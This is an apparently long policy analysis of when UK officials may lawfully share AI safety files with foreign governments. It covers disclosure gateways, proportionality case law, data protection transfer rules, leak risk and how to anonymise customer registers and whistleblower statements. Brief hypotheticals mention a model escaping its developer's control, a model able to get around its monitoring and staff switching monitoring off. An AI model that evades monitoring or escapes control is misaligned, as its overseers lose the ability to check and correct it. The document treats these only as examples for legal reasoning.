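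The National Security and Investment Act 2021 comes closer to what an official would want. It lets the government examine and block acquisitions that threaten national security, and buyers must notify it of many deals in sensitive sectors such as AI. Section 54 allows the Secretary of State to give information received under the Act to overseas public authorities for listed purposes, including national security. An official would not have to wait for an annual report or point to a criminal investigation.

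But the section covers only information that the government received under that Act. Suppose a foreign company tried to buy the computing provider in the invented file, and the government obtained the customer register while reviewing the deal. Section 54 might then allow the official to send the three entries to an ally. If an AISI employee had received the same register during a safety test, section 54 would not apply, even though the entries, the danger and the ally were the same.

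The table sets out the main routes. Data protection law applies in addition to the British and European conditions wherever the information identifies people.

| Legal basis | Who may disclose | What | To whom | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK executive power | Ministers and their departments | Information that no statute, contract or duty of confidence protects, or that its supplier agrees to share | Any government or international body | No other rule forbids it |
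| UK intelligence legislation | The intelligence agencies | Information they hold for their functions | Foreign partners, where those functions require it | Disclosure is necessary for the agency's functions or another purpose in the legislation |
| ASI Security Bill, clause 35 (May 2026 draft, not law) | The Home Secretary | Contents of the annual report or its restricted annex | Any government; relevant international organisations | Material contribution to reducing ASI risk; necessary and proportionate; limits on onward disclosure so far as practicable |
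| EU AI Act, Article 78(5) | The European Commission and member states | Confidential information obtained under the Act | Regulatory authorities outside the EU | Necessary; a confidentiality arrangement already in place |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General | Reports of critical safety incidents and protected employees' reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies; no foreign governments | Strong consideration of trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security |
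| Enterprise Act 2002, sections 243 and 244 (as enacted) | UK public authorities | Information from competition and consumer protection work, with exceptions | Overseas public authorities | Helps an investigation or legal proceedings; serious enough; harmful material left out so far as practicable |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021, section 54 | The Secretary of State | Information received under the Act | Overseas public authorities | A listed purpose, such as national security |

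## Testing whether a disclosure is necessary and proportionate

An official who has found a legal power to disclose still has to decide whether to use it and how much of the file to share. Many gateways permit only "necessary" disclosures, and some, including clause 35 of the ASI Security Bill, also require them to be proportionate. If the information is about identifiable people, European human rights law imposes both requirements even if the gateway contains neither.

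Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Under Article 8(2), a public authority may interfere with it only if the law allows the interference and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. Passing personal information to another authority is a separate interference from collecting it. The official must therefore justify sharing the details of the customers in item C, even though the government already has them.

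In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a free expression case involving the same phrase, the European Court of Human Rights held that "necessary" is stricter than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable", but does not mean "indispensable". The government has to show a pressing social need. Canadian officials would no doubt find all of AISI's correspondence with whistleblowers useful, but that does not make it necessary to send it to them. A warning about a dangerous model, however, can be necessary even if Canada would probably have discovered the danger itself three months later, because the disclosure does not have to be the only way for Canada to find out.

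Items A and B identify a company and its model but no individuals, so Article 8 may not apply to them. The company might still be able to rely on the Convention's protection of property, or on a gateway that requires proportionality regardless of who is affected. Even where neither applies, the test is a sensible way to organise the decision.

### The four stages in British law

The leading British case on proportionality is the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the whole British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The Act that gave the Treasury this power required such orders to be proportionate to the risk. The bank challenged the order and won, by five votes to four on proportionality.

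Lord Reed was one of the four dissenters, but later courts have adopted his account of how to test proportionality, which drew on the Canadian case *R v Oakes*. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) sets out the version that the court confirmed in 2025. Adapted to disclosure, the questions are:

1. **Aim.** Is the purpose of the disclosure important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
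2. **Connection.** Is there a rational connection between the disclosure and that purpose?
3. **Alternatives.** Could the government do something less intrusive without compromising the purpose?
4. **Balance.** Does the disclosure strike a fair balance between the rights of those affected and the general interest?

A disclosure has to pass all four parts of the test. In their narrow senses, "necessity" is mostly the question about alternatives and "proportionality" is the question about balance. Lawyers also use "proportionality" for the whole test, which causes some confusion.

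The question about alternatives, in Lord Reed's wording, is whether a less intrusive measure could be used without "unacceptably" compromising the objective. An official does not have to choose a less intrusive measure that would work badly, such as a warning too vague for the recipient to tell which model it concerns, but does have to choose one that would work about as well as the planned disclosure.

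The Treasury's order failed because it singled out one bank. According to the summary of the judgment, the risk was inherent in banking, and Bank Mellat's access to British markets was no more dangerous than that of comparable banks. The majority therefore thought that excluding only Bank Mellat was arbitrary and out of proportion to anything the order could achieve. The dissenters thought there were good reasons for not restricting other Iranian banks, and would have given the Treasury more latitude.

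An official could easily make the same mistake with item A. Suppose AISI's tests show that one developer's model can break into networks, and AISI already knows that three rival models can too. A warning that named only the first model would damage one company and leave the ally unaware of the threat from the other three. The official should name all four, or describe the capability without naming any. If AISI has tested only one model, the official should say so in the warning.

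The majority also objected that the Treasury's justification in court differed from the one ministers had given Parliament. An official who writes down the reasons before sending anything is less exposed to this criticism. The bank also won on procedure, by six to three, because the Treasury could have heard from the bank before making the order and did not. That reasoning might help a developer that found out only afterwards that the government had named it to another country, though the court accepted that the government need not consult where doing so would be impractical or defeat the purpose.

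#### How closely courts would look

The UK Supreme Court has been more deferential to the government since *Bank Mellat*, in which it examined a national security decision in detail. Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment in that case, subjected the Treasury's evidence to what he called "an exacting analysis", as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) noted. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, challenged the freezing of his assets under sanctions that the UK had imposed to put pressure on Russia over its war against Ukraine. He lost by four votes to one.

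Solicitors Journal's *Sanctions after Shvidler* draws two lessons that would also matter for disclosures. First, in foreign policy and national security, courts give ministers a wide margin at every stage of the test, including the questions about alternatives and balance. Second, a sanctioned person can no longer win just by arguing that freezing their assets makes no difference to Russian policy. By the same reasoning, a company could probably not defeat a disclosure by showing that warning one ally would not by itself prevent an AI disaster.

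A British court would therefore be unlikely to overrule a minister who had gone through the four questions honestly and on decent evidence. This puts most of the responsibility on the officials who apply the test before the disclosure. They should require a stronger case for a disclosure than for a sanction that does comparable harm, because the government can lift a sanction but cannot make a foreign government forget what it has read. A sanctioned person can also apply for licences to use frozen money, which reassured the majority in *Shvidler*, who called it "a form of safety valve".

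### The German test: could the state collect it again?

The four questions leave a lot to judgement. Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, has a more precise test for when a state wants to use information it collected for another purpose. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) dealt with the Federal Criminal Police Office's powers to fight international terrorism, which included bugging homes, searching computers remotely and sharing the results with foreign authorities. Lawyers, journalists, a doctor and members of parliament had challenged these powers.

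The court requires the official to consider whether, if the state didn't already have the information, the constitution would allow it to collect the information now, by comparably intrusive means, for the recipient's purpose. The court calls this a "hypothetical recollection of data". If the police may tap a phone only to prevent threats to life or comparably serious harm, they can't give the recordings to an authority that wants to use them against petty fraud.

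The test has two parts:

- The new purpose must be of comparable weight. It must protect interests, or help detect crimes, serious enough to have justified collecting the information in that way.
- The information must give the recipient a specific basis for further investigation in the individual case, aimed at a serious crime or at a danger that threatens at least in the medium term.

The second requirement is deliberately looser than the rule for collection. The police normally need signs of a fairly concrete danger before they start covert surveillance, but they do not have to show such a danger again when they share what they found. The exceptions are recordings from inside homes and data from remote computer searches, for which the original threshold applies each time. The court also declined to apply the test mechanically, so a recipient may receive information that it could not have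 collected itself, for instance because it has a different job. The court compared the legal basis for sharing to a double door, because the sender needs legal authority to share the information and the recipient needs its own authority to receive and use it.

The same test applies to foreign recipients, with some allowance for the differences between legal systems. The recipient's law doesn't have to mirror German law, and its categories of serious crime may differ. The court even counted international exchange as a benefit, because a country that wants foreign intelligence has to offer some of its own. It nevertheless held that parts of the provision on foreign sharing were too broad. (It also required assurance that the recipient would respect human rights, which is a separate step for the official.)

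Judge Michael Eichberger agreed with much of the general approach but thought the majority demanded too much of the legislature. The majority replied that without the requirement of comparable weight, limits on purpose would be practically meaningless in security matters. That seems right, because requiring a grave reason for collecting information protects nobody if the state can then use the information for a trivial one. But the standard has been hard to turn into legislation. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) also found parts of a 2017 Act unconstitutional, even though the Act was meant to implement the earlier ruling.

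The German test does not bind a British official and was designed for covert surveillance, not customer registers, but it is still helpful for item C. Suppose the government demanded the register to find out who was using large amounts of computing power for dangerous AI development, and an ally wants the three relevant entries to stop an attack on its hospitals. That purpose is as important as the original one, and the entries give the ally something specific to investigate. If the ally instead wanted the register to find companies that were evading import duties, disclosure would fail the test, however close the alliance.

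The test works less well for items A and B, since AISI doesn't interfere with anyone's private life by testing a model. The closest equivalent is to ask whether the developer would have been asked for access, or forced to give it, for the recipient's purpose. For example, a developer that let AISI test its model for safety is very unlikely to have given access to help a foreign ministry negotiate a trade deal.

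### Canada's contribution test

Canada's Security of Canada Information Disclosure Act sets a lower threshold, but it governs sharing between federal institutions inside Canada and does not authorise any disclosure to a foreign government. It is still a useful model for drafting the test, because few statutes divide the decision so clearly.

Under section 5, a federal institution may give information to another institution on a statutory list if it is satisfied that the disclosure will contribute to the recipient's lawful responsibilities regarding activities that undermine the security of Canada, and will not affect anyone's privacy "more than is reasonably necessary in the circumstances". Activities that undermine security include espionage, terrorism and widespread interference with critical infrastructure. When it discloses the information, the sender must also provide information about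 its accuracy and the reliability of the method used to obtain it.

The original 2015 version only required information to be "relevant" to the recipient's responsibilities. Parliament changed "relevant" to "contribute" in 2019. Almost anything about AI is relevant to a cybersecurity agency, but a report that repeats what the agency already knows contributes nothing. "Contribute" is still a weaker test than "necessary", because information can help without meeting a pressing need.

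The practical argument for the weaker word is that the sender often doesn't know what the recipient is working on, so it can usually tell whether the information would help but not whether the recipient needs it. The Act makes up for the weaker word by applying the stricter standard to the disclosure's effect on privacy, and by generally requiring recipients to destroy or return personal information they don't need. This works reasonably well among institutions under one parliament and one set of courts. A British official sending material abroad can't count on anyone to enforce the duty to destroy it, so the case for a full necessity test before disclosure is stronger.

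The statement on accuracy is worth copying for foreign disclosures too. "The model can break into computer networks" could mean that it succeeded once in 50 attempts on a simplified network with the model's safeguards switched off, or that it succeeded nearly every time against realistic defences. An ally that can't tell which is meant might shut down a hospital system unnecessarily or ignore a real emergency. For item A, the statement should cover the model version, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and whether anyone has repeated the test. The official can provide all of this without revealing the test tasks. For item C, the statement should separate what the provider has verified, such as payment records, from what customers told it about their plans.

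### How the number of recipients changes the risk

The balance also depends on how many governments receive the information. Thurnherr argues that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but does not put a number on it. A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. If each recipient has a chance *p* of leaking the information in a given year, and the recipients are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is

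1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, one recipient has a 98% chance of keeping the secret for a year. The chance that five recipients all keep it is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of a leak. With thirty recipients, the chance of a leak is about 45%.

| Assumed yearly chance per recipient | 1 recipient | 5 recipients | 30 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 45% |
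| 5% | 5% | 23% | 79% |

The 2% is an illustrative assumption, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Nobody publishes a reliable leak rate for governments, partly because successful spying often goes undetected.

Recipients also differ in how careful they are, which the calculation ignores. If one of the five has a 20% chance of leaking and the others stay at 2%, the total risk rises from 9.6% to about 26%. Dropping that one recipient would reduce the risk more than dropping three of the others. The risk within each government also depends on how many people see the document and on what systems, so sharing it with three cleared specialists in one country may be safer than sharing it with 300 officials in another.

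Recipients are also not independent. If all thirty read the document on one shared network, a single break-in could expose every copy. Such links mean leaks tend to happen together. In the extreme case where either all recipients leak or none does, the chance of a leak is 2% for thirty recipients, the same as for one. But a body with a secretariat and a shared network also adds places where the document could be stolen, which the formula leaves out.

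The chance of a leak also grows with time. It is the same 9.6% whether one recipient holds a secret for five years or five recipients hold it for one year. Some AI information stops being sensitive sooner than that. If open models match the capability in item A after about six months, the warning needs protection for only that long, and the chance of a leak among thirty recipients falls to about 26%. A description of how to elicit a dangerous capability (item B) may stay useful to attackers for much longer, because they can try the same approach on the next model.

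Finally, the formula gives only the chance of a leak. It leaves out the harm a leak would do, the possibility that a recipient misuses the information without leaking it, and the good that thirty informed governments could do. A 45% chance of leaking one sentence may be acceptable when a 2% chance of leaking a set of instructions is not.

### Three items and two recipients

Suppose the official is considering two recipients. One is a close ally that has its own AI security institute and hospitals that already use the model. The other is an international body with 30 member governments, some of which have no testing staff and no hospitals that use the model. Preventing serious harm to the public is clearly an important enough aim in both cases, so the decision depends on the other three questions.

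#### Item A: the conclusion

Disclosing item A to the ally passes the necessity and proportionality test without much difficulty. The ally can act on it by limiting the model's access to hospital networks or watching for attacks. Leaving out the model's name would be less intrusive, but the hospitals would not know which model to restrict. The developer's interests must be weighed against patients' safety. The developer may lose some business if the warning gets out, and it has a fair complaint if the finding is weak, which is another reason to state the finding's accuracy.

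Naming the model to the 30-member body is harder to justify, because the name has only a weak connection to the aim for members that don't use the model. A less intrusive warning would describe the kind of attack and the defences that work against it, and members that turn out to use the model could then ask for its name. This would protect the developer and is probably good enough for most members. If nearly all 30 countries already used the model, the less intrusive warning would no longer be enough, and the official could justify naming the model to every member even at a 45% risk of a leak, since a leaked warning would hardly help an attacker.

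#### Item B: the tests

The ally's institute could use item B to check the finding before the government takes expensive measures. But it may not need the whole item for that. AISI could invite two or three of the ally's experts to London to watch the tests or run them on British machines, without taking copies home. It could also send the scoring rules and a few harmless sample tasks. If these options would let the ally check the result, the question about alternatives rules out sending the full set. If the ally has to test a different version of the model on its own secure systems, the official might be able to justify sending the relevant tasks, but not the rest.

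Disclosing item B to the 30-member body fails on nearly every ground. Members without testing staff could not use it, and those with testing staff could check the result for everyone else, so 30 copies are unnecessary. A leak of the tests would also increase the risk that the disclosure is meant to reduce. Even a large benefit to a few members could not outweigh a substantial chance of such a leak.

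#### Item C: the customer register

The ally could have a good claim to the 3 relevant entries but has none to the other 3,997, because sending only the 3 would achieve as much. Considering the alternatives is enough to rule out sending the rest, so nobody has to weigh the privacy of thousands of customers against public safety.

In practice, the UK may not know which entries are relevant. The ally might have a list of suspects and want to search the register for them. It would be less intrusive for the ally to send its list and for British officials to do the search. If the list is too secret to send, cryptographic methods called private set intersection let the two parties find the names on both lists without showing each other the rest. The German court foresaw such exchanges in 2016 and required a clear legal basis for sending data abroad to compare it with foreign records.

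German case law also gives a reason to refuse a request for the full register. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched large sets of records for Islamist "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until called on. *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional* (2019) recounts how the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that this preventive screening had been unconstitutional, because the general threat of terrorism was not enough without a more specific danger. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 10 November 2020* (2020) added that data-mining a database shared by police and intelligence services makes the interference with rights more serious and needs a particularly weighty justification. An ally that asked for all 4,000 entries to look for suspicious patterns would be proposing something similar.

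The UK should not give the 30-member body even the 3 entries unless the customers are active in all 30 countries. If they operate in two countries, only those two governments have a reason to know who the customers are. The UK can tell those governments directly and give the full body a summary without names.

### Whether catastrophic risk justifies any disclosure

The method so far works only if the benefits of a disclosure can be compared with its harms. Some people believe advanced AI could kill much or all of humanity. If they are right, the benefits always seem to outweigh the harms.

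The argument is easy to state in numbers. Let *r* be the amount by which a disclosure reduces the probability of a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let *q* be the chance of a leak, *H* the harm from a leak, and *P* the harm to the people and companies in the file. On a simple cost-benefit view, the official should disclose if

*r* × *L* > *q* × *H* + *P*

If the catastrophe would kill a billion people and the disclosure reduces its probability by one in a million, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, which outweighs the privacy of 4,000 customers. Nobody could show that the reduction isn't one in a million. A test based on this reasoning is a weak safeguard because it would permit any disclosure, including sending the customer register and the whistleblower's statement to all 30 governments.

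Dismissing the risk would be a poor answer. Courts accept that very serious dangers justify action on less certain evidence, and a government would be reckless to ignore a 5% chance of catastrophe. Better answers mostly concern *r* and *H*.

#### Requiring specific evidence

The German court faced a similar problem with terrorism, where the harm is grave and the plans are hidden. It allowed the police to act before they could predict the precise course of events, if specific facts pointed to an impending danger to an exceptionally important interest. For terrorism, the police may not even need to know the type or time of the attack if a person's own conduct makes an attack in the not too distant future specifically probable. But the court rejected covert surveillance on "purely precautionary" grounds and did not accept general experience in place of facts about the case.

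In AI, a failed safety test, a model that escaped its developer's control or an unexplained purchase of computing power would count as a specific fact. The general belief that superintelligence could be fatal would not count, even if true, because it supports every possible disclosure equally and so gives no basis for choosing between them.

An unprecedented catastrophe might give little specific warning, so an evidence threshold suited to burglary, or even terrorism, could be met too late. This is a serious objection to a uniform threshold, but not to one that rises with the burden on the people affected. Item A burdens no individual, so it could go to an ally on weak evidence, provided the official admits that the evidence is weak. Sending customers' names requires much stronger evidence.

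The ControlAI draft bill has a model for this test in its emergency powers. Before ordering a company to stop a dangerous activity in an emergency, the minister would have to consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how the order would affect lawful activities, and whether something less restrictive would be enough. The order would have to state the evidence and would expire after at most six months unless renewed. The draft requires the minister to consider these three factors even with the prospect of superintelligence, and it could have required the same for disclosures.

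#### Counting catastrophic harms on both sides

If tiny chances of catastrophe count in favour of disclosure, they also count against it. If sending item B to 30 governments lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million through better defences but raises it by two in a million through leaks, the expected result is 1,000 additional deaths. The official has no reliable way to tell probabilities this small apart, so the size of *L* is not in itself a reason to disclose item B, though it is a reason to work out carefully which effect is larger.

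The size of *L* also doesn't affect the question about alternatives. As far as the official knows, sending the 3,997 irrelevant entries wouldn't reduce the risk at all, so it has no expected benefit, however large *L* is. If someone argues that one of those customers might be dangerous, the official should ask for the evidence about that customer, and search the register for others like them, before sending the rest.

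#### Disclosing in stages

The official can usually disclose the file in stages. The official could send the ally item A today, with a statement of its accuracy. If the ally's experts have doubts, the official could show them some of the tests next week. If they find signs that one of the three customers is preparing an attack, the official could send them that customer's entry the same day. Each step helps the official judge whether the next is needed and leaves later steps available, whereas sending the full file at the start can't be undone.

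Staging is a disadvantage when hours matter, because each extra request takes time and the people who can approve it may be asleep. The official can reduce the delay by preparing the later packages in advance and agreeing with the ally on what would trigger their release. Skipping a stage may still be right in a real emergency, but the official should base that decision on the specific emergency and be able to say what would happen in the time saved.

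#### Counting the cost of silence

Officials are biased towards withholding information because they are more likely to be investigated and blamed for a leak than for an attack that a warning might have prevented. A fair test has to correct for this by requiring them to consider what will probably happen if the government stays silent. The German court also described protecting life and liberty as a constitutional duty of the state, and ranked security equally with other important constitutional values.

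The official should assess the harm of withholding information as carefully as the benefit of disclosing it, by asking who would be harmed, how soon, and whether they could find out another way. For item A, hospitals abroad would be harmed, perhaps within months, and they would probably not learn of the danger until attackers had the capability too. For most of item C, the official would struggle to name anyone who would be worse off. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a strong reason to send the ally a short warning quickly, but a weak reason to send the other 3,997 names.

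## Protecting personal data and whistleblowers

The three customer entries that an ally needs are still personal data, and so is the whistleblower's statement. Data protection law has its own rules for sending personal data abroad, and a disclosure that passes the necessity and proportionality test can still break them.

People turn up in AI safety files in several ways:

- Customers of a computing provider appear in its register.
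- Researchers appear in emails, test reports and access logs, usually because they were doing their jobs.
- Suspected offenders may appear in any of these records, often before anyone has proved anything.
- Whistleblowers appear as the authors of statements, and sometimes in what other witnesses say.
- Users appear in incident logs. If a developer lost control of a model for three hours, the log may contain a stranger's questions about an illness or a divorce.

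Data protection law covers living individuals, not companies. An entry in item C for a large company is personal data only where it identifies someone, such as the employee who manages the account. If a researcher rents computing power in her own name, the whole entry is personal data.

### Which British rules apply

Under the UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), the rules for a transfer depend on who sends the data and why.

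#### Ordinary departments

A department that isn't fighting crime follows the UK GDPR, the general data protection regulation that the UK kept when it left the EU. The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) rewrote its chapter on transfers with effect from 5 February 2026. A department can now send personal data abroad in three situations:

1. The government has approved transfers to that country or organisation in regulations.
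2. Appropriate safeguards protect the data, such as a binding agreement between the British body and the foreign one.
3. An exception for specific situations applies. The most useful one here covers transfers that are necessary for important reasons of public interest.

When a transfer relies on an approval or safeguards, people's protection after the transfer, taken as a whole, must be "not materially lower" than in the UK. The old standard was "adequate" protection, which the EU's Court of Justice interprets as "essentially equivalent". The new wording sounds looser, but British courts will have to decide how much looser.

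Approvals don't help much with AI warnings. The US approval covers companies that have joined a certification scheme, not the government, and the Canadian one covers commercial organisations. The non-binding AI memoranda don't count as safeguards of this kind either. AISI's department would probably have to use the public interest exception to send an urgent warning that names people. The 2025 Act lets ministers specify in regulations when a transfer counts as necessary in the public interest. They could use this power to cover certain warnings about dangerous AI, without waiting for an AI bill.

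#### Police and others fighting crime

Part 3 of the 2018 Act covers "competent authorities" when they act for law enforcement purposes, which include preventing threats to public security. The Act's list of these authorities includes the police and most government departments. If AISI's department sent an ally the three entries to help stop a crime, Part 3 would probably apply instead of the UK GDPR.

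The transfer must be necessary for a law enforcement purpose. It also needs an approval, appropriate safeguards or "special circumstances", such as an immediate and serious threat to the public or national security of the UK or another country. The recipient must normally be a foreign authority with comparable functions, or an international organisation that does law enforcement work, so a foreign AI institute may not qualify. The police, but not ordinary departments, can send data directly to someone else, such as a hospital that is about to be attacked, if this is strictly necessary and going through the foreign authorities would be too slow.

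Ministers can get this wrong even in serious cases. In the UK Supreme Court case *Elgizouli v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), the US had asked Britain for evidence about Maha Elgizouli's son, an alleged member of a terrorist group in Syria involved in murdering American and British citizens. Britain first wanted a promise that prosecutors would not use the evidence, directly or indirectly, in a case that could end in a death sentence. The US offered to rule out only direct use. In June 2018, according to the court's case summary, the Home Secretary agreed to send the evidence without any assurance.

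The court held that this was unlawful. Seven justices heard the case, which centred on the missing assurance (6KBW, *After Elgizouli*). But the Home Secretary lost because he had not considered his duties under the Data Protection Act, not because the common law forbade the transfer (Butler, 2020, *Elgizouli v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). Without approval or safeguards, he needed special circumstances, and he had not assessed whether the Act's conditions for them were met. Woods (2020), in *Data protection, the death penalty and mutual legal assistance in criminal law*, concludes that "substantial compliance" with the Act is not enough. The UK sent the evidence later in 2020, after the US Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not seek the death penalty.

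An official who hurriedly emailed the three entries to an ally's police could easily repeat the Home Secretary's mistake. An imminent attack on a hospital would probably count as special circumstances, but the official still has to consider the conditions and record the justification.

Part 3 also requires the sender, as far as possible, to distinguish suspects from witnesses, and facts from personal assessments. If the official marks the three customers only as "relevant", foreign police may read that as "suspected", even though renting a lot of computing power is not a crime and one of the three might be a victim whose account the attackers stole.

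#### Intelligence agencies

Under section 109, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ may send personal data abroad if this is necessary and proportionate for their statutory functions, or for certain other purposes in the Acts that govern them. They don't have to show that protection in the recipient country is close to British standards. So if AISI lawfully gave the three entries to GCHQ, GCHQ could pass them to a Five Eyes partner more easily than AISI could.

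The 2025 Act made this route available to some other bodies. If a police force and an intelligence agency are jointly responsible for processing data, a minister can now designate that work under Part 4 if national security requires it. Section 109 then replaces the Part 3 conditions. Computer Weekly's *UK data reforms become law* reported that civil society groups complained the Act would give the government and police "expansive access" to personal data. Their worry seems justified for transfers abroad, because the same police officer could send the same name to the same country under a much shorter test when an intelligence agency is involved.

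| Sender | Rules | Main conditions for a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary department, not fighting crime | UK GDPR | Approval, safeguards or a specific exception |
| Police or department fighting crime | Part 3 | Necessary; approval, safeguards or special circumstances; suitable recipient |
| Intelligence agency, or police in designated joint work | Part 4, section 109 | Necessary and proportionate for the agency's functions, or another purpose in the legislation |

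#### When national security overrides the rules

The UK GDPR conditions also do not always apply. According to *National security and defence exemption*, a guide from the data protection regulator (the ICO), a department can be exempt from the transfer rules where this is required to safeguard national security, which can include international cooperation. The processing must still be lawful. Many AI warnings could qualify for this exemption, but the official must explain why following the ordinary rules in that particular case would harm national security.

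Part 3 has a similar exemption, but the transfer must still be necessary for a law enforcement purpose, and the limits on onward transfers still apply.

#### What "lawful and necessary" would add

The words "lawful and necessary" in clause 35 of ControlAI's bill would add almost nothing to Part 3 and section 109, which already require necessity. They would add more where a minister relies on an approval under the UK GDPR, because an approved transfer needs no separate justification for sending the data abroad.

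A requirement in the disclosure power that a transfer be "necessary" would matter most where the national security exemption applies. The exemption only switches off provisions of data protection law, so the minister would still have to show why the recipient needed the names. A requirement that the transfer be "lawful" would not help, since a transfer that uses the exemption properly is lawful.

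The draft doesn't settle which set of rules the Home Secretary would follow. Under clause 38 of the bill, developing superintelligence wholly abroad would not be an offence, so a disclosure about a foreign laboratory might not help prevent a crime. Part 3 would then apply only if the aim was to prevent a threat to public security. The Home Secretary should decide which rules apply before sending anything, because Part 3 allows different recipients from the other set.

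### European and American rules

Part 3 began as the British version of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, so a French or German police officer faces similar questions. Article 35 of the directive sets the general conditions. Articles 36 to 38 cover adequacy decisions, safeguards and exceptions, and Article 39 covers recipients that are not law enforcement authorities.

The two systems now differ most on onward transfers. Under Article 35, the authority that sent the data, or another in the same member state, must authorise any onward transfer to another country. It must weigh the seriousness of the offence, the original purpose and the level of protection in the new country. British law has the same basic rule, but in 2025 the UK Parliament added an emergency exception. The British sender may now let the recipient pass data on without asking first if this is necessary to prevent an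 immediate and serious threat and permission would come too late. The recipient must then tell the UK without delay.

This change is sensible for item C. If an ally discovers at night that one of the three customers is about to attack a hospital in Norway, it shouldn't have to wait until morning for a reply from London. The drawback is that the ally decides what counts as an emergency.

British officials also have to check whether data in their files came from Europe. If French police supplied one of the three entries, Part 3 requires French authorisation before the UK sends it to a third country, with a similar exception for emergencies. The European Commission decided to let EU police send data to their British counterparts without further authorisation, initially for four years, and renewed the arrangement in December 2025. It could withdraw the decision if Britain became an easy way to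 avoid EU law, so the UK has an interest in following the Part 3 rule carefully.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 limits what intelligence agencies do with personal information they collect through signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages. The agencies may pass on information about foreigners only if they could pass on the same type of information about Americans. Before giving it to a foreign government or an international organisation, they must take due account of the purpose of sharing it, the nature and extent of the information, and the possible harm to the person. People in designated countries, including the UK, can complain and have a special court review the outcome.

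This would help a British researcher if the US intercepted their messages and wanted to send them to Japan. It wouldn't help the three customers in item C, because the order covers what American agencies collect through signals intelligence, not files an ally gives them. The order also doesn't require a foreign recipient to have laws like America's.

The order was still in force in September 2025, eight months after the change of president, when the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the EU–US data transfer arrangement that depends on it. Its oversight has weakened, however, because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has a reviewing role under the order, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed three members. A president can also revoke an executive order without Congress's approval, so a British official should check its current status before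 treating it as a safeguard.

### Taking names out of the customer register

Legal routes matter less if the official can remove the personal data. Several techniques remove it to different degrees, so it makes sense to start with the one that removes the most and try one that removes less only if the recipient can't use the result.

Leaving information out protects people best, because a recipient cannot leak what it never received. The 3,997 irrelevant entries have already been removed from item C, and the official should check the remaining three line by line. The ally may need a customer's identity and recent use of computing power, but probably not the account manager's mobile number or last year's invoices. In an incident log, the official can usually delete users' conversations and keep the times and the model's actions.

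Aggregation replaces individual records with totals. For example, the 30-member international body could learn that three customers of a British provider had used computing power in a pattern consistent with dangerous AI development. But totals for small groups can still reveal information about individual customers. If the official reported the three customers' combined usage, any one of them could subtract its own share and learn how much the other two used together. If one customer accounted for nearly all of the usage, the total would reveal roughly how much that customer used. Reporting a range, or just the number of customers, is safer.

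With masking, the official keeps a record but replaces the name with a general label. The US National Security Agency (NSA) usually does this with Americans who appear in its reports, using labels such as "named US person 1". A reader who needs the identity has to ask for it and give a reason. The official could send the ally three masked entries and release a name once the ally explained how it would use it. Masking only protects people if someone is prepared to refuse requests with weak justifications, such as "for operational reasons". A good justification would be "this customer's account controls the servers now attacking our hospitals".

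Pseudonymisation replaces each name with a consistent code, and the sender keeps the key. Unlike masking, it lets the recipient link records over time. If customer K7 appears in six monthly reports and its usage doubles each month, the recipient can see the pattern without knowing who K7 is.

The code has to be random. If an official created it with a hash function, a formula that turns a name into a fixed string of characters, an ally that knew the formula could run every company name in the public register through it and look for matches. This would take an ordinary computer seconds. Random codes prevent this, as long as the key never leaves London.

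Even then, the rest of the record may identify the customer, for example if only one company in Britain bought that many chips in March. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot realistically identify anyone. A foreign intelligence service with its own databases often can identify people, so officials should treat coded entries sent to one as personal data.

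### A whistleblower in a team of 12

These techniques work worse for item D. If the statement reaches the employer, the employer starts with 12 names and can rule people out.

Suppose the whistleblower describes a meeting that six of the 12 people in the group attended. Three of those six could see the training logs mentioned in the statement, and only one of the three had joined the company by the date of an earlier incident that the whistleblower also witnessed. No single detail identifies the whistleblower, but together they leave one person. As a rule of thumb, if each detail fits half the remaining people, three details reduce a group of 12 to one or two. Even if the employer can't narrow the group to one person, it could stop trusting all three people who attended the meeting and could see the logs, including the two who said nothing.

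Replacing the name with "Witness 1" changes none of this, and could make it worse if the pseudonym links several statements by the same person. The official should instead pick out the facts the ally needs and put them in new words. For example, "I was in the meeting on Tuesday evening when Anna turned off the monitoring" could become "staff turned off the monitoring during a training run in May". The original wording should stay in London because colleagues may recognise the person's writing style.

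A better option is to confirm the claim in another way. If the whistleblower says that the model can get around its monitoring, AISI could test the model and send the ally the result. The ally then gets a finding it can use that contains nothing from the team. AISI would have to take care that its choice of test didn't reveal the tip. It should also be honest about how many sources it has, because an ally that received both the rewritten statement and a general assessment based on it might think that two independent sources agreed.

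Sometimes no version of the information is both safe to share and useful. If only one person saw what happened and the ally needs to know what that person saw, any accurate account identifies the witness to the employer. The official then has to choose between withholding the information and accepting the risk, preferably after asking the whistleblower.

### When the recipient needs the name

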